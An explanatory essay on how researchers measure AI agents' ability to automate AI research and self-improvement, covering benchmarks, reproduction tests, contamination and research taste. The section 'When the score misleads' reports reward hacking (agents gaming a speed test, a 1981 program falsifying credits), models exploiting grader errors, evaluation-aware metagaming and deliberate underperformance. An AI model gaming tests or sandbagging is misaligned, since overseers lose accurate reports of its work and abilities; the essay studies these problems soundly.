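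Anthropic calls this an open-ended research project, while Kirgis and colleagues list it among the automatically verifiable ones. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the agents could try any method and use a fixed score to check whether it had worked. Much of AI research also requires deciding what would count as success.

The top of Anthropic's scale was also a result a real model had achieved, whereas many of RSI Bench's limits are impossible to reach. So although both scores are shares of a gap, the 97% on Anthropic's scale isn't comparable to the 29.7% on RSI Bench.

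OpenAI's internal score is harder still to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published in July to announce the model, introduced an "RSI Index" built from real AI research tasks, such as debugging research systems, running machine-learning experiments and improving another model. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model, scored 57.9% on the index, and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. Under the same heading, OpenAI lists four individual evaluations, on which Sol scored 68.3% for debugging, 61.1% for writing fast code for chips, 50.3% for training small models after pre-training, and 9.69% for NanoGPT, which involves training a small language model. These four scores average 47%, about ten points below the index, so OpenAI must weight them unequally or include other tasks.

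虎嗅网 points out that OpenAI hasn't published the full tasks, the weights or the formula, and warns against reading 57.9% as a pass rate or as the distance covered towards RSI. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which supports that caution. The individual scores are also uneven. Terra, a cheaper model in the same family, did better than Sol on NanoGPT and on training small models. The index is still useful to OpenAI, which can apply the same tasks to each new model, but outsiders can only note that it rose by 16.2 points.

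The table shows how little these results have in common.

| Test | Bottom of the scale | Top of the scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, in METR's logs | No attempt passes | Every attempt passes | 97% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Anthropic's speed test | The starting code | No limit | About 52 times as fast (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| Anthropic's April experiment | The weak model alone | The strong model after training on correct answers | 97% of the gap (Claude agents) |
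| OpenAI's RSI Index | Unpublished | Unpublished | 57.9% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| RSI Bench | A working baseline | The theoretical best | 29.7% of the gap (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The same work can look very different on different scales. Suppose a training program takes 100 minutes, a person cuts this to 25 minutes and an agent cuts it to 2. The speed-ups are 4 times and 50 times, so the agent looks far better. If the score is the share of the gap between 100 minutes and zero that each closes, the person gets 75% and the agent 98%. If the pass mark is a 4-fold speed-up, both pass and get the same score. A forecaster needs to know the scale before deciding whether a rising score is a warning.

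The tests also differ in how easily agents can check their progress, and agents do best where checking is easy. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) gives the examples of optimising code, rebuilding existing software and finding security flaws, where agents complete projects that would take human experts days or weeks. Anthropic's speed test is this kind of task. RSI Bench lets agents use a validation script as often as they like, but they may need to do a training run before each check of a new training method, and success on the script still has to carry over to the hidden test.

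### The same engineering without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without a score, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, credits for chips and full access to the web, but couldn't look up the answers because the papers weren't public. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

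Blind peer review is unreliable, though it would have been cheaper. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and a rerun would have rejected about half of those accepted. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers and mention only those accepted.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers the agents wrote, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions close to those the authors took, but dismissed them after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Within ten hours, both agents had given up their most ambitious aims. They also had other AI systems review their drafts over dozens of rounds, but mostly responded by adding caveats and never got an acceptance. Both spent less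 than half of their $3,000 budget.

The study has obvious weaknesses: it covers two papers, the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model or tools probably didn't cause them. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to test some of them.

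Two of the failures also appear in RSI Bench, where Yi and Gosai found that agents stop early and test the wrong ideas. Darvin Yi, quoted by 凤凰网, thinks human researchers have some drive, perhaps stubbornness, that keeps them going through round after round of improvements. It is unclear how long this difference will last. If agents mostly lack persistence, companies could perhaps train it in quite quickly, and scores would jump. Learning to choose the right ideas may take longer, and tasks with a fixed goal test that only in part. Other researchers have built separate tests of how well models choose experiments.

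### Improving a product and improving the improver

Suppose an agent spends a week making a translation program more accurate. The program is better, but the agent is no better at improving programs. If the agent instead rewrites its own code and can then make the same kind of improvement to other programs in half the time, it has become better at its job. Recursive self-improvement requires this to happen repeatedly. A better product can also help with research, as faster training code does, but the help doesn't grow unless people or agents keep finding further improvements.

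In OpenAI's best-known example from 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the post-training (the training that follows pre-training) of Luna, a smaller model in the same family. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, an OpenAI researcher said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work. That is substantial automation, but it can't show a loop of self-improvement, because the useful, cheap model that Sol helped to make was much worse than Sol at AI research. Luna scored 41.9% on OpenAI's own RSI Index, against Sol's 57.9%.

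The distinction is easy to miss when the product is itself a research agent. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called AIDE², in which one agent rewrites the code of another. The rewrites leave the underlying language models unchanged and alter only the harness, the code that controls how an agent searches for solutions, what it remembers and how it checks its work. After each rewrite, AIDE² runs the new agent on a set of AI research tasks with a fixed budget and grades its solutions on data the agent never sees. It keeps the rewrite only if the grade beats the best so far.

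In eight days without human help, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company Weco AI had developed by hand over two years scored 0.749. The highest grade is partly luck, because the best of 99 rewrites would typically score about two and a half standard deviations above the average even if none had any real effect. Luck can't explain the whole gain, though, because the final agent also matched or beat the hand-built one on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike anything it had been selected for.

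AIDE² produced a better research agent, but the run didn't test whether that agent was also better at improving agents. Weco's hand-built agent, not the improved ones, wrote the rewrites throughout the eight days. Since the improver stayed the same, there was no particular reason for improvements to come faster, and they didn't. AIDE² accepted rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85.

Srikanth and colleagues then ran an "ignition test". They put one of the improved agents in charge of the rewriting and compared it with the hand-built agent, starting both from the same code. Each agent had three runs of 50 steps. The final grades averaged 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the hand-built one. The improved agent got near its final grade in about 20 steps, while the hand-built agent took about 40, which could mean the improved agent is more efficient. The researchers consider the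 result inconclusive because three runs per agent were too few for such noisy results, and more would have cost too much.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, show that even this much evidence is rare. They read 114 studies of self-improving systems, 90 of which described their own systems as recursive self-improvement, and compared each study's claims with its tests. They argue that a study needs a swap test to show that the improver has got better. This test gives an earlier and a later version of the improver the same starting system and budget, then compares the systems they produce. The ignition test follows essentially this design.

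Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four isolated the improver in this way. A common substitute is to compare a run in which the improver may change with one in which it stays fixed. This shows whether allowing changes helps over a whole run, but not whether the later improver would do better from the same starting point, because the system it works on has also changed by then. Of the 90 studies, 60% tested the final system on tasks that had played no part in selecting changes. Only 22% checked two or more repetitions of the whole process, so the other 78% could be reporting one lucky run.

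Even a clear win in a swap test would show only one gain. In an accelerating loop the gains must grow, and to establish that, Chen and colleagues would want repeated swap tests that account for the total cost. These tests would be about as direct an early warning as anyone could design. Because they are expensive, the companies with the most chips are best placed to run them.

Researchers can also improve an improver themselves. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) presents a model of the same name, trained on records of changes to machine-learning code so that it learns which kinds of change tend to work. The paper reports that this training raised the average medal rate on MLE-Bench Lite, a set of data-science competitions, from 39% to 61% with the same search software. On a separate benchmark, the share of tasks on which the model matched the best known result rose from 50% to 70%. People designed the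 training, so these results don't test whether the new model could train a still better successor.

### When the score misleads

Agents sometimes raise a score without doing what the test is supposed to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. According to 虎嗅网, EURISKO, a self-modifying program from 1981, learned to falsify the credits in its list of discoverers. Srikanth and colleagues had agents speed up small chip programs on an isolated test, then put the results into real training code to see how much of the speedup remained. By this measure, the original agent gamed the test in 55% of 38 cases. The final agent still gamed it in 32%, below the hand-built agent's 39%. The drop from the original agent's rate is encouraging, especially because AIDE² hadn't selected for it.

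In another case, a scoring script crashed on every test case whenever one failed, and an AIDE² rewrite repaired the script instead of exploiting the bug. The agent behaved well, but its ability to change how its own work was scored was a weakness in the setup. RSI Bench keeps the hidden test out of the agent's reach. Scale also has agents attack each grader before accepting a task, and has a model check the records of trial attempts for rule-breaking.

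When another model does the grading, the model being graded can exploit its errors. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy on a hidden check stayed the same. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues found that language-model reviewers accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human-written ones. They also argue that the quality of the test limits how good a self-improving agent can become, because nothing pushes the agent to improve further once it does well on the test. Their system therefore replaces its graders with better ones as the agents improve, checking each replacement against examples with known answers. This may be good for training agents, but it makes early warning harder, because a flat score could hide rapid progress if the grader has become stricter.

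Models can also recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", meaning a model's written reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded. Such a model might focus on whatever the grader checks and neglect the rest, so that its score overstates its usefulness in ordinary research. A model can also deliberately underperform without saying so, so a low score doesn't show that it lacks the ability.

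## Reproducing past research, from rerunning code to rebuilding a breakthrough

A published result gives test builders a research problem whose answer they already know. Unlike the new results that RSI Bench requires, a past result sets the top of the scale at something people have achieved, and later work has often shown that the result mattered.

Reproducing past research also tests many skills at once. To rebuild a training method, an agent has to design experiments, write code, prepare data, keep a training run going and notice when a number looks wrong. One early mistake can spoil everything after it. Suppose a project has ten steps that must all work. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 35% of such projects, and one that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish about 82%. Tests of the separate steps would show only a modest gain even though the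 share of projects finished had more than doubled.

End-to-end reproduction, in which an agent rebuilds a past result through every stage, is worth considering as an early warning signal. Anthropic calls reproducing research a prerequisite for doing original research. The conference slides for *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) suggest that one such test could help monitor AI's ability to improve itself. What a success means depends on how much help the agent got, which ranges from all of the original code to little more than a question.

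### Rerunning code that already works

*CORE-Bench* (2024) gives agents the most help. It has 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest of its three levels, the agent gets a paper's code and data, along with a file of basic instructions. It has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the results. An early agent scored 60% at the easiest level. According to Clark's *Automating AI Research*, the best system scored about 21.5% at the hardest level in September 2024. In December 2025, one of the benchmark's creators declared it solved after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95.5%.

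Better models explain only part of this rise. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), GPT-5 scored 26.7% at the hardest level using the benchmark's own harness. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues ran the same model with OpenAI's Codex harness, and it scored 84.6%. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the team had also corrected the benchmark after finding errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as an answer left in a file from an earlier run. But on identical tasks, changing the harness raised GPT-5.4's score from 51% to 95%. GPT-5 probably had much of this ability when it came out in August 2025, and a forecaster watching the leaderboard would have missed it.

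CORE-Bench is now saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in the corrected version, and several other agents solved all but one. Agents did about as well on 19 extra tasks, most of them from physics, engineering and economics. They were much worse at judging their own work. Over repeated runs they passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence was no guide to which answers were right. This weakness would matter a great deal in original research, where no grader has the answer.

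*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that the benchmark's papers come from CodeOcean, a site for runnable research code, which favours projects that already reproduce. The benchmark therefore leaves out a common difficulty, since in some fields more than half of computational results fail to reproduce even with the original code and data.

### Working from the paper alone

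*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce a paper's results by writing the code from scratch. Each agent received one of 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, along with clarifications from the paper's authors. It could browse the web but not look at the authors' code. The researchers then ran each submission on a clean machine, so that an agent could not simply type in the right numbers.

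The 20 papers have 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria in total, which the researchers developed with an author of each paper. Some criteria cover whether the code looks correct, others whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper's. The score is a weighted average. Suppose a paper has two experiments and the second counts three times as much as the first. An agent that meets every criterion for the first and a fifth of those for the second scores (100 + 3 × 20) / 4, or 40%. Grading one attempt by hand can take tens of hours, so a language model did most of the grading. Its grades agreed fairly well with those of human graders.

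Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the main test, with 21.0%. Code that looks right earns credit even if it never runs, so this score doesn't necessarily mean that the model reproduced a fifth of the results. The agents' programs ran for an average of 5.5 minutes, which suggests that few repeated a paper's full experiments.

Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who held or were working towards doctorates in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts reached 41.4% after 48 hours, against 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. The model was ahead in the early hours but barely improved after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. All these models are long out of date, but the human score is still a useful reference. It is a more realistic target than 100%, since even a paper's original code is often incomplete or contains bugs.

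### The speedrun and its hints

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) is based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a version of GPT-2, a small language model, to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, competitors set 21 successive records, cutting the time from 45 minutes to under 3. Some of the gains came from new algorithms and others from using the chips better. The code for every record is public, so anyone can see what changed each time.

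The benchmark turns 19 of the steps between records into tasks. An agent gets the code for one record and tries to match the next. It may get no help, or any combination of three hints: pseudocode, which outlines the changes in a form close to code; a description in ordinary language; and a short mock paper. The score is the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovers:

share recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − next record)

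Suppose the old record is 10 minutes and the next one is 8. An agent that reaches 9 minutes 12 seconds has saved 48 of the 120 seconds and scores 40%. One that changes nothing scores 0, and one that slows training to 11 minutes scores −50%. Zhao and colleagues average this share over all the tasks, so a record that saved a few seconds counts as much as one that saved many minutes.

They tried five ways of organising an agent's search for solutions. The table gives each model's best average.

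| Hints given | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 46% | 41% | 26% | 31% |
| Pseudocode only | 43% | 20% | 23% | 18% |
| Description only | 26% | 10% | 19% | 14% |
| Mock paper only | 25% | 20% | 24% | 34% |
| None | 20% or less | 20% or less | 20% or less | 20% or less |

Without hints, o3-mini's score fell by more than half. Most of that loss came from removing the pseudocode. When o3-mini was given only a description in words of what the human record-holder had done, it recovered about a quarter of the speed-up, so it depended on someone translating the idea into something close to code. New information didn't always help. One record relied on a software feature that was probably too recent to be in the models' training data, and when Zhao and colleagues supplied documentation for it, o3-mini's score on that record fell from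 10% to 6%.

In a further experiment, closer to end-to-end reproduction, o3-mini received all three hints but had to work through the records in order, building each time on its own previous code. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, about 20% of the second, and none of the third. When it had started from the human code instead, it had recovered about 60% of the second. Errors carried over from one step to the next, which testing each record separately had not revealed.

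All four models date from early 2025 or earlier. OpenAI's later NanoGPT evaluation doesn't show how newer models compare with them, because OpenAI hasn't published how it calculates the score.

### Withholding the method

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) used five papers that had won recognition at AI conferences in 2025. The researchers kept each paper's data, its tests and the older methods it improved on, but removed its new method. The agent had to find its own method that beat the older ones on the paper's tests. To check their setup, the researchers put the missing method back and closely reproduced the published scores.

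An agent running GPT-5 beat the best older method in only 1 of 15 attempts, but in that attempt it also beat the method in the published paper, scoring 0.589 against 0.463. The best result alone would suggest that AI could already outdo a prize-winning paper, and the average alone would suggest that it could hardly do research at all. Both matter to a forecaster because a company that can afford 15 attempts may need only one to succeed, provided it can identify the successful one.

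The benchmark's own scale divides the agent's score by the paper's, which can make failures look like near misses. On one task, the older method scored 86.75, the paper's method 88.01 and the agent's best attempt 80.42. The agent gets 91% on this scale, although it did worse than the older method it had been given, and would get about −500% on the speedrun's scale.

Garikaparthi and colleagues also told the agent the core idea of the missing method. They concluded that carrying out ideas was a bigger obstacle than having them. In one case, the agent understood the idea, which was to train on artificial data from a second model, but its second model never produced any data, and the final result was under 2% of the paper's. On another task, however, the hint raised the agent's score to 83% of the paper's, from a best of 49% without help, so the evidence is more mixed than their conclusion suggests.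 When the agent chose its own ideas, they were very similar. In more than 20 attempts at one task, every method was a variation on the same recipe.

Newer models did only somewhat better. GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 62% of the papers' scores, compared with 39% for GPT-5, but it ran with more time and a larger budget.

### Starting from a question

Some tests withhold the experimental design as well. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a research question from a published study, along with the data and the measures to use. In one of the 30 main tasks, the agent investigates how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. It has to discover that accuracy is highest when the information is at the start or the end.

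The score combines the share of the agent's claims that are right with the share of the paper's findings that the agent recovers. If a paper has five findings and an agent makes four claims, two of which match those findings, the agent scores 44 out of 100. The best agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 46.7 in tests done mainly in August 2025. The agents made most of their errors in planning experiments and drawing conclusions, and few in coding. On a study of racial bias in medical predictions, every agent missed the central step, which was to remove all signs of race from the patients' notes before adding a single label back. Without that step, the agents couldn't isolate the label's effect.

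*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports much higher scores with newer models. Du and Chung took three papers from ICLR, another leading AI conference, and split each into about ten findings. Six agents, running a mix of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, got the main question and the experimental setup but had no web access. The agents worked in Station, a simulated research community in which agents choose their own directions and publish papers for one another. A supervising agent held them to their plans, and they were regularly prompted to consider whether human researchers would find the work interesting.

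The agents recovered 62.7% of the findings on average, while OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-5.5 and the same amount of experiment time, recovered 15.4%. As with CORE-Bench, the software around the model made a large difference. GPT-5.5 both wrote and graded the final reports. This is risky because, as Chen and colleagues warn, a grader can share the errors of the model that guided the work. But human experts graded a sample without knowing which system had produced it, and they mostly agreed with GPT-5.5's scores.

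The findings the agents missed tended to be the deeper ones. One of the papers studied an AI that solves box-pushing puzzles. The agents found signs that it formed plans, but missed that it planned forwards from the start and backwards from the goal at the same time. They scored lowest, at 41.9%, on the task that gave them the most freedom.

*Rebuilding a breakthrough* would go further than any of these tests. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was introduced in a 2017 paper on machine translation. A tester could give an agent the data and computing power of that time and ask only for a better translation system. Whether the agent can do the work is a separate question from what we can learn about its judgement from such a short brief.

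### Has the model seen the answer?

The most obvious reason to distrust a good score is contamination, which means that the model's training data included the test's solution or discussion of it. The problem is worst for the most important results. For example, any recent model's training data includes the transformer paper, many working versions of the code and years of commentary. Blocking the web doesn't solve this. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) acknowledges that test builders can prove the answers never entered an agent's workspace, but not that they were absent from the model's training data.

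It is hard to say how much this raises scores. Wang and colleagues compared studies from before and after each model's knowledge cut-off, the date at which its training data ends, and found no consistent advantage for the older ones. On tasks of medium difficulty, GPT-5 scored 44.5 on older studies and 23.1 on newer ones, but on hard tasks it scored 22.6 on older studies and 31.0 on newer ones. Each of these groups had only five to seven studies, so the comparison could easily have missed a sizeable effect.

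Disguising a known discovery doesn't always stop a model from recognising it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a fairly small OpenAI model pairs of rival theories and asked it to pick the one that reinterpreted what scientists already knew. The model was right 87% of the time when the theories had their usual names, but only 48% of the time, about chance, when the researchers renamed everything. It still picked Einstein's relativity every time, because the formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called.

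Defenders of these tests can reply that a model may know about a result and still be unable to rebuild it. The speedrun models may well have seen the records in training, and they were also given detailed hints, yet none recovered even half of the speed-up. A low score is therefore good evidence that a model lacks the ability. But a warning would have to rest on high scores, which contamination makes doubtful.

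A better remedy is to use results too new to be in the training data. Garikaparthi and colleagues chose papers from 2025, limited searches to pages from before October 2024 and blocked 160 web addresses connected with the papers. Du and Chung went further and gave their agents two questions without any reference paper. Some of the agents' findings closely matched work that human researchers released after the models' cut-offs. This is the cleanest evidence so far, although each question had only one run, and Du and Chung picked the promising findings by hand.

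The papers from 2025 were probably not in GPT-5's training data, but they may well be in that of its successors. If scores on a fixed set of papers rise from one generation of models to the next, the gain could come from better research ability, from training on the papers, or from both. Forecasters would need a new set of equal difficulty for each generation, and nobody has shown how to guarantee equal difficulty.

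### Training only on old text

A more drastic solution is to train a model only on text from before the discovery. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed such a test for artificial general intelligence (The Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon'*, October 2026). To pass, a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

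The cut-off year determines how much help the model gets. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity, the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and a prediction that gravity bends light. A model with a 1911 cut-off would still have to find the mathematics of curved spacetime and the right equations. With a 1904 cut-off, it would have to work out far more by itself.

Researchers have begun to build such models. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one called TypewriterLM and a way to check it for leaks. The researchers ask the model about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If it correctly answers a question about an event after its cut-off, later text has probably got into its training data. They also measure how well the model predicts text about each event. Its predictions should get worse around the cut-off date, and they do. These checks catch leaked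 facts better than leaked ideas. For example, a modern preface to an old physics book might describe gravity as the curvature of spacetime without mentioning any event after the cut-off.

It would be much easier to tell a current model to ignore what it has learned since a given date. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) studies prompts that do this, including one that tells the model to assume it never learned of anything after that date. But the knowledge stays in the network, and an observer can't verify that the model isn't using it. Such prompts are unlikely to work on a model that recognises relativity from its algebra alone.

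For AI research, an old-text model would be a weak substitute for the model forecasters want to assess. A model with a cut-off of early 2017 would miss most of the code and scientific writing that today's models learn from. Its developers would also have to redo the later stages of training without using data from newer models. If it failed to invent the transformer, it would be unclear whether a current model lacks the necessary creativity or the old-text model had learned too little. Training an old-text model at the scale of a frontier model could settle this, but at enormous cost.

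Passing Hassabis's test would be very strong evidence of scientific ability, but the warning would probably come late. If most AI research consists of smaller steps, AI could greatly accelerate it without being able to match Einstein.

### What a past success can't show

Past results are easier to reach with present tools. Zhao and colleagues dropped one of the speedrun records because the whole gain came from upgrading PyTorch, a standard software library. An agent rebuilding work from 2017 would benefit from hundreds of such improvements. Test builders can freeze the software and limit the computing power to what researchers had at the time. Even if some advantage remains, it will be the same for every model they test, so it affects the level of the scores more than the trend. But with that advantage, rebuilding a two-year project in a week doesn't prove that an agent can do two years of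 new research in a week.

The wording of a task can also reveal the idea. Du and Chung asked whether a language model's outputs have "low-rank structure", meaning that a few underlying patterns account for most of them. People ask this only if they suspect that the answer is yes, and that suspicion was a large part of the original insight. *Reconstruction* (2026) instead gives a model only the list of works that a paper cites, with identifying details removed, and tests whether the model can propose the paper's idea. But the paper's authors chose that list knowing the idea, so the list is also a hint. The speedrun without hints reveals less, since "make training faster" says nothing about the method, but the agent still knows that a solution exists. Researchers working on a new problem don't know this and have to decide when to give up. Adding some questions whose correct answer is "no effect"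 would remove part of the agent's advantage.

A deeper objection is that an agent can implement an idea, or even find one that works, without understanding anything new. *EurekaBench* (2026) argues that correct solutions don't necessarily bring scientific insight and may even hinder it. This is a reason not to use reproduction to measure scientific discovery in general, but it may matter less for AI research. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, argued that the field mostly advances by scaling up something that works, seeing what breaks and fixing it. He thought AI could not yet invent radical new ideas and might not need to. Anthropic makes the same argument, noting that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart. If they are right, an agent that can reliably turn any described idea into a working experiment would speed up research a great deal, even with people supplying the ideas.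 But Clark and Anthropic both have an interest in the claim, and neither measures how much past progress came from the rare large ideas. If most of it did, implementation alone will bring diminishing returns.

Nearly all of these tests are small. Garikaparthi and colleagues excluded papers that needed more than one modest chip, and Wang and colleagues excluded any that required large-scale training. Methods that work on small models often fail on larger ones, as happened with the method behind the Claude agents' 97% result in AI safety. But the speedrun's third record introduced Muon, a new rule for adjusting a network's weights during training that later proved useful for much larger language models. A small contest can therefore produce an advance that matters to frontier companies, though nobody could have been sure that Muon would matter to them when it set the record.

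For early warning, it even helps if AI can do research at small scale before it can at large scale. Clark expects the first model that trains its own successor from start to finish to be a small one, because frontier models cost far more and depend on the work of many people. The lead time would be the period between that model and the first frontier model to do the same. It could be short, since a company that saw the small version work would have a strong reason to pay for the large one.

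The last objection is that tests built on famous results include only ideas that worked, while researchers also spend much of their time on ideas that don't. An agent that accepts every hypothesis would do well on such a test but badly in a laboratory. FIRE-Bench gives some protection, because it penalises false claims. About two-thirds of its best agent's false claims contradicted the published finding and only about a tenth were plausible alternatives, so the test rarely penalised the agent for reaching a different but reasonable conclusion. A fuller solution would include failed ideas as well. Companies have good records of these, but scientists seldom publish them.

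### What a series of breakthroughs would have to show

Forecasters cannot estimate a rate of progress from the date when AI reproduces a single breakthrough. To estimate how much time remains, they need a series of past advances of rising difficulty, ranked without looking at AI's results. They could rank the advances by how many months human teams needed, or by how many groups had tried and failed. If they ranked the advances by when models reproduced them, the series would only describe what had already happened.

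Giving models hints could provide warning before they succeed unaided. Suppose models reproduced each of four advances from pseudocode about nine months before they could do it from the goal alone. When a model first reproduces the fifth and hardest advance from pseudocode, forecasters can expect unaided success in about nine months. If the gaps had instead shrunk from nine months to six, four and then two, they should expect it much sooner. No one has published a series like this. The speedrun has the necessary hint levels, but Zhao and colleagues tested models from only one period.

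Each success would also have to be repeatable. GPT-5 won only once in 15 attempts on ResearchGym, which shows why one impressive run shouldn't count. A reasonable rule might require success in, say, eight of ten runs within a fixed budget. Testers would also have to try several harnesses, since a poor one could delay the warning by months.

Finally, the steps in the series have to be connected to the pace of progress, and the only completed example is discouraging. METR dated the faster pace at Anthropic to October 2025, and CORE-Bench's builders declared it solved that December, too late to warn of it. If someone had tested GPT-5 with a better harness when it came out in August, the high score would have come about two months before the faster pace began. That is too little time for a government to act, and nobody knew in August that AI's ability to rerun published code was a sign of faster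 progress to come. The harder tests might give more warning, but they haven't existed long enough for anyone to know.

Advances that companies have made recently and kept secret are probably the best candidates for the top of the series. They are the least likely to be in public training data, they require work at close to frontier scale, and the company knows what it took to develop them. If a team took six months to develop a training method and an agent can rebuild it from the goal alone in two weeks, the company has fairly direct evidence of how fast its next method might arrive. The company would have to make sure that its own code and internal discussions were not in the agent's training data, and outsiders would learn the result only if the company disclosed it.

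## Measuring research taste when the task description says little

When an agent reproduces a known result, somebody has already judged the project worthwhile. In new research, choosing the project takes research taste, which is much harder to test than coding. *TastyBench*, a research update from December 2025, divides research taste into strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. Tactical taste includes designing experiments that can distinguish between two hypotheses and interpreting ambiguous results.

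### Why taste matters to forecasts

No company has enough chips to test every idea. Suppose a team can run 100 experiments a month and one in twenty leads to an improvement, so it finds five improvements a month. If the team gets better at choosing experiments and one in ten succeeds, it finds ten, which would have required twice as many chips with its old judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, therefore treat taste as a multiplier on experimental compute. By their definition, a researcher who reaches the same result with half the computing time has twice the taste.

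Once experiments are waiting for chips, faster coding only makes the queue longer. Forecasts of how much AI will speed up AI research therefore depend heavily on how quickly research taste improves. Until recently, forecasters had to set that rate by expert judgement.

### One task at three levels of detail

A test of research taste has to leave some choices open, but the more it leaves open, the harder it is to interpret a success. Suppose a small language model makes too many arithmetic mistakes. There are eight plausible fixes, such as adding worked solutions to its training data or having it read numbers one digit at a time, and two of them work. A tester could set the task in three ways.

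| Brief | Wording | Chance of success by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | "Make the model read numbers one digit at a time, retrain it with these settings and report its accuracy on this test." | No guess needed |
| Intermediate | "Raise the model's accuracy on this test. Here are eight approaches. You have time to try one." | 25% |
| Minimal | "Make the model better at arithmetic." | Unknown |

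An agent that succeeds with the detailed brief has shown only that it can carry out instructions, because the person who wrote the brief made all the decisions that required research taste.

With the intermediate brief, an agent that picks at random succeeds a quarter of the time. Suppose an agent with good taste would succeed three-quarters of the time, and the tester initially thinks the agent is equally likely to have good taste or to pick at random. One success should then raise the tester's estimate that the agent has good taste from 50% to only 75%.

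The minimal brief tests the most, because the agent has to think of the approaches itself and decide how to measure improvement. But the agent could also succeed through luck, or by remembering from something it has read that processing numbers digit by digit helps. A failure might also tell us little about the agent's taste, because the agent may have interpreted the goal differently. For example, it might connect the model to a calculator, which gets every sum right, when the tester wanted the model to do the arithmetic unaided. Comparing results across briefs, as the speedrun did with its hints, at least shows how much the extra detail helped.

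Repeated trials help if the tasks differ. Running the arithmetic task ten times would show little, because an agent that happens to favour one working approach will succeed every time. If the tester instead sets five different tasks, each with eight approaches of which two work, an agent that guesses will succeed on at least four tasks only 1.6% of the time, while the agent with good taste will do so 63% of the time. A good result is then unlikely to be luck, but the agent could still be remembering solutions it has read, so the tasks also have to be new. The tester can catch different readings of the goal by having the agent write down its interpretation before it starts.

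If the agent has time to try several approaches, the number of tries is more informative than whether it succeeds, because any agent that tries all eight approaches will find one of the two that work. Guessing takes three tries on average, while an agent with perfect taste needs only one, so perfect taste is worth as much as tripling the compute. If only two approaches in 80 worked, guessing would take 27 tries on average. Taste is therefore worth most in research with many dead ends.

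### Predicting which of two ideas works better

The simplest choice with a measurable answer is between two ideas. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of ideas from conference papers that had tested both, for example two ways of getting past a model's safety training. Models had to pick the idea that had done better on more of the paper's benchmarks. The test set had 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea that appeared after June 1, 2024, the training data cutoff of their main model, GPT-4.1.

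Without extra training, GPT-4.1 got 51.9% right, even with a tool that searched older papers for relevant evidence. After Wen and colleagues trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs, it got 77%. Other models without this training, including o3, also scored around 50%. These scores may understate the models' ability, because Wen and colleagues tested each model on every pair in both orders and counted its answer as wrong if it changed with the order. Random guessing would score 25% under this rule.

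The trained model could have been using a shortcut. A paper's new method usually beats the older methods in the same paper, so a model could do well by picking the newer idea. But the trained model was about as accurate on pairs where the older idea had won. It also remained accurate when the researchers attached the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas.

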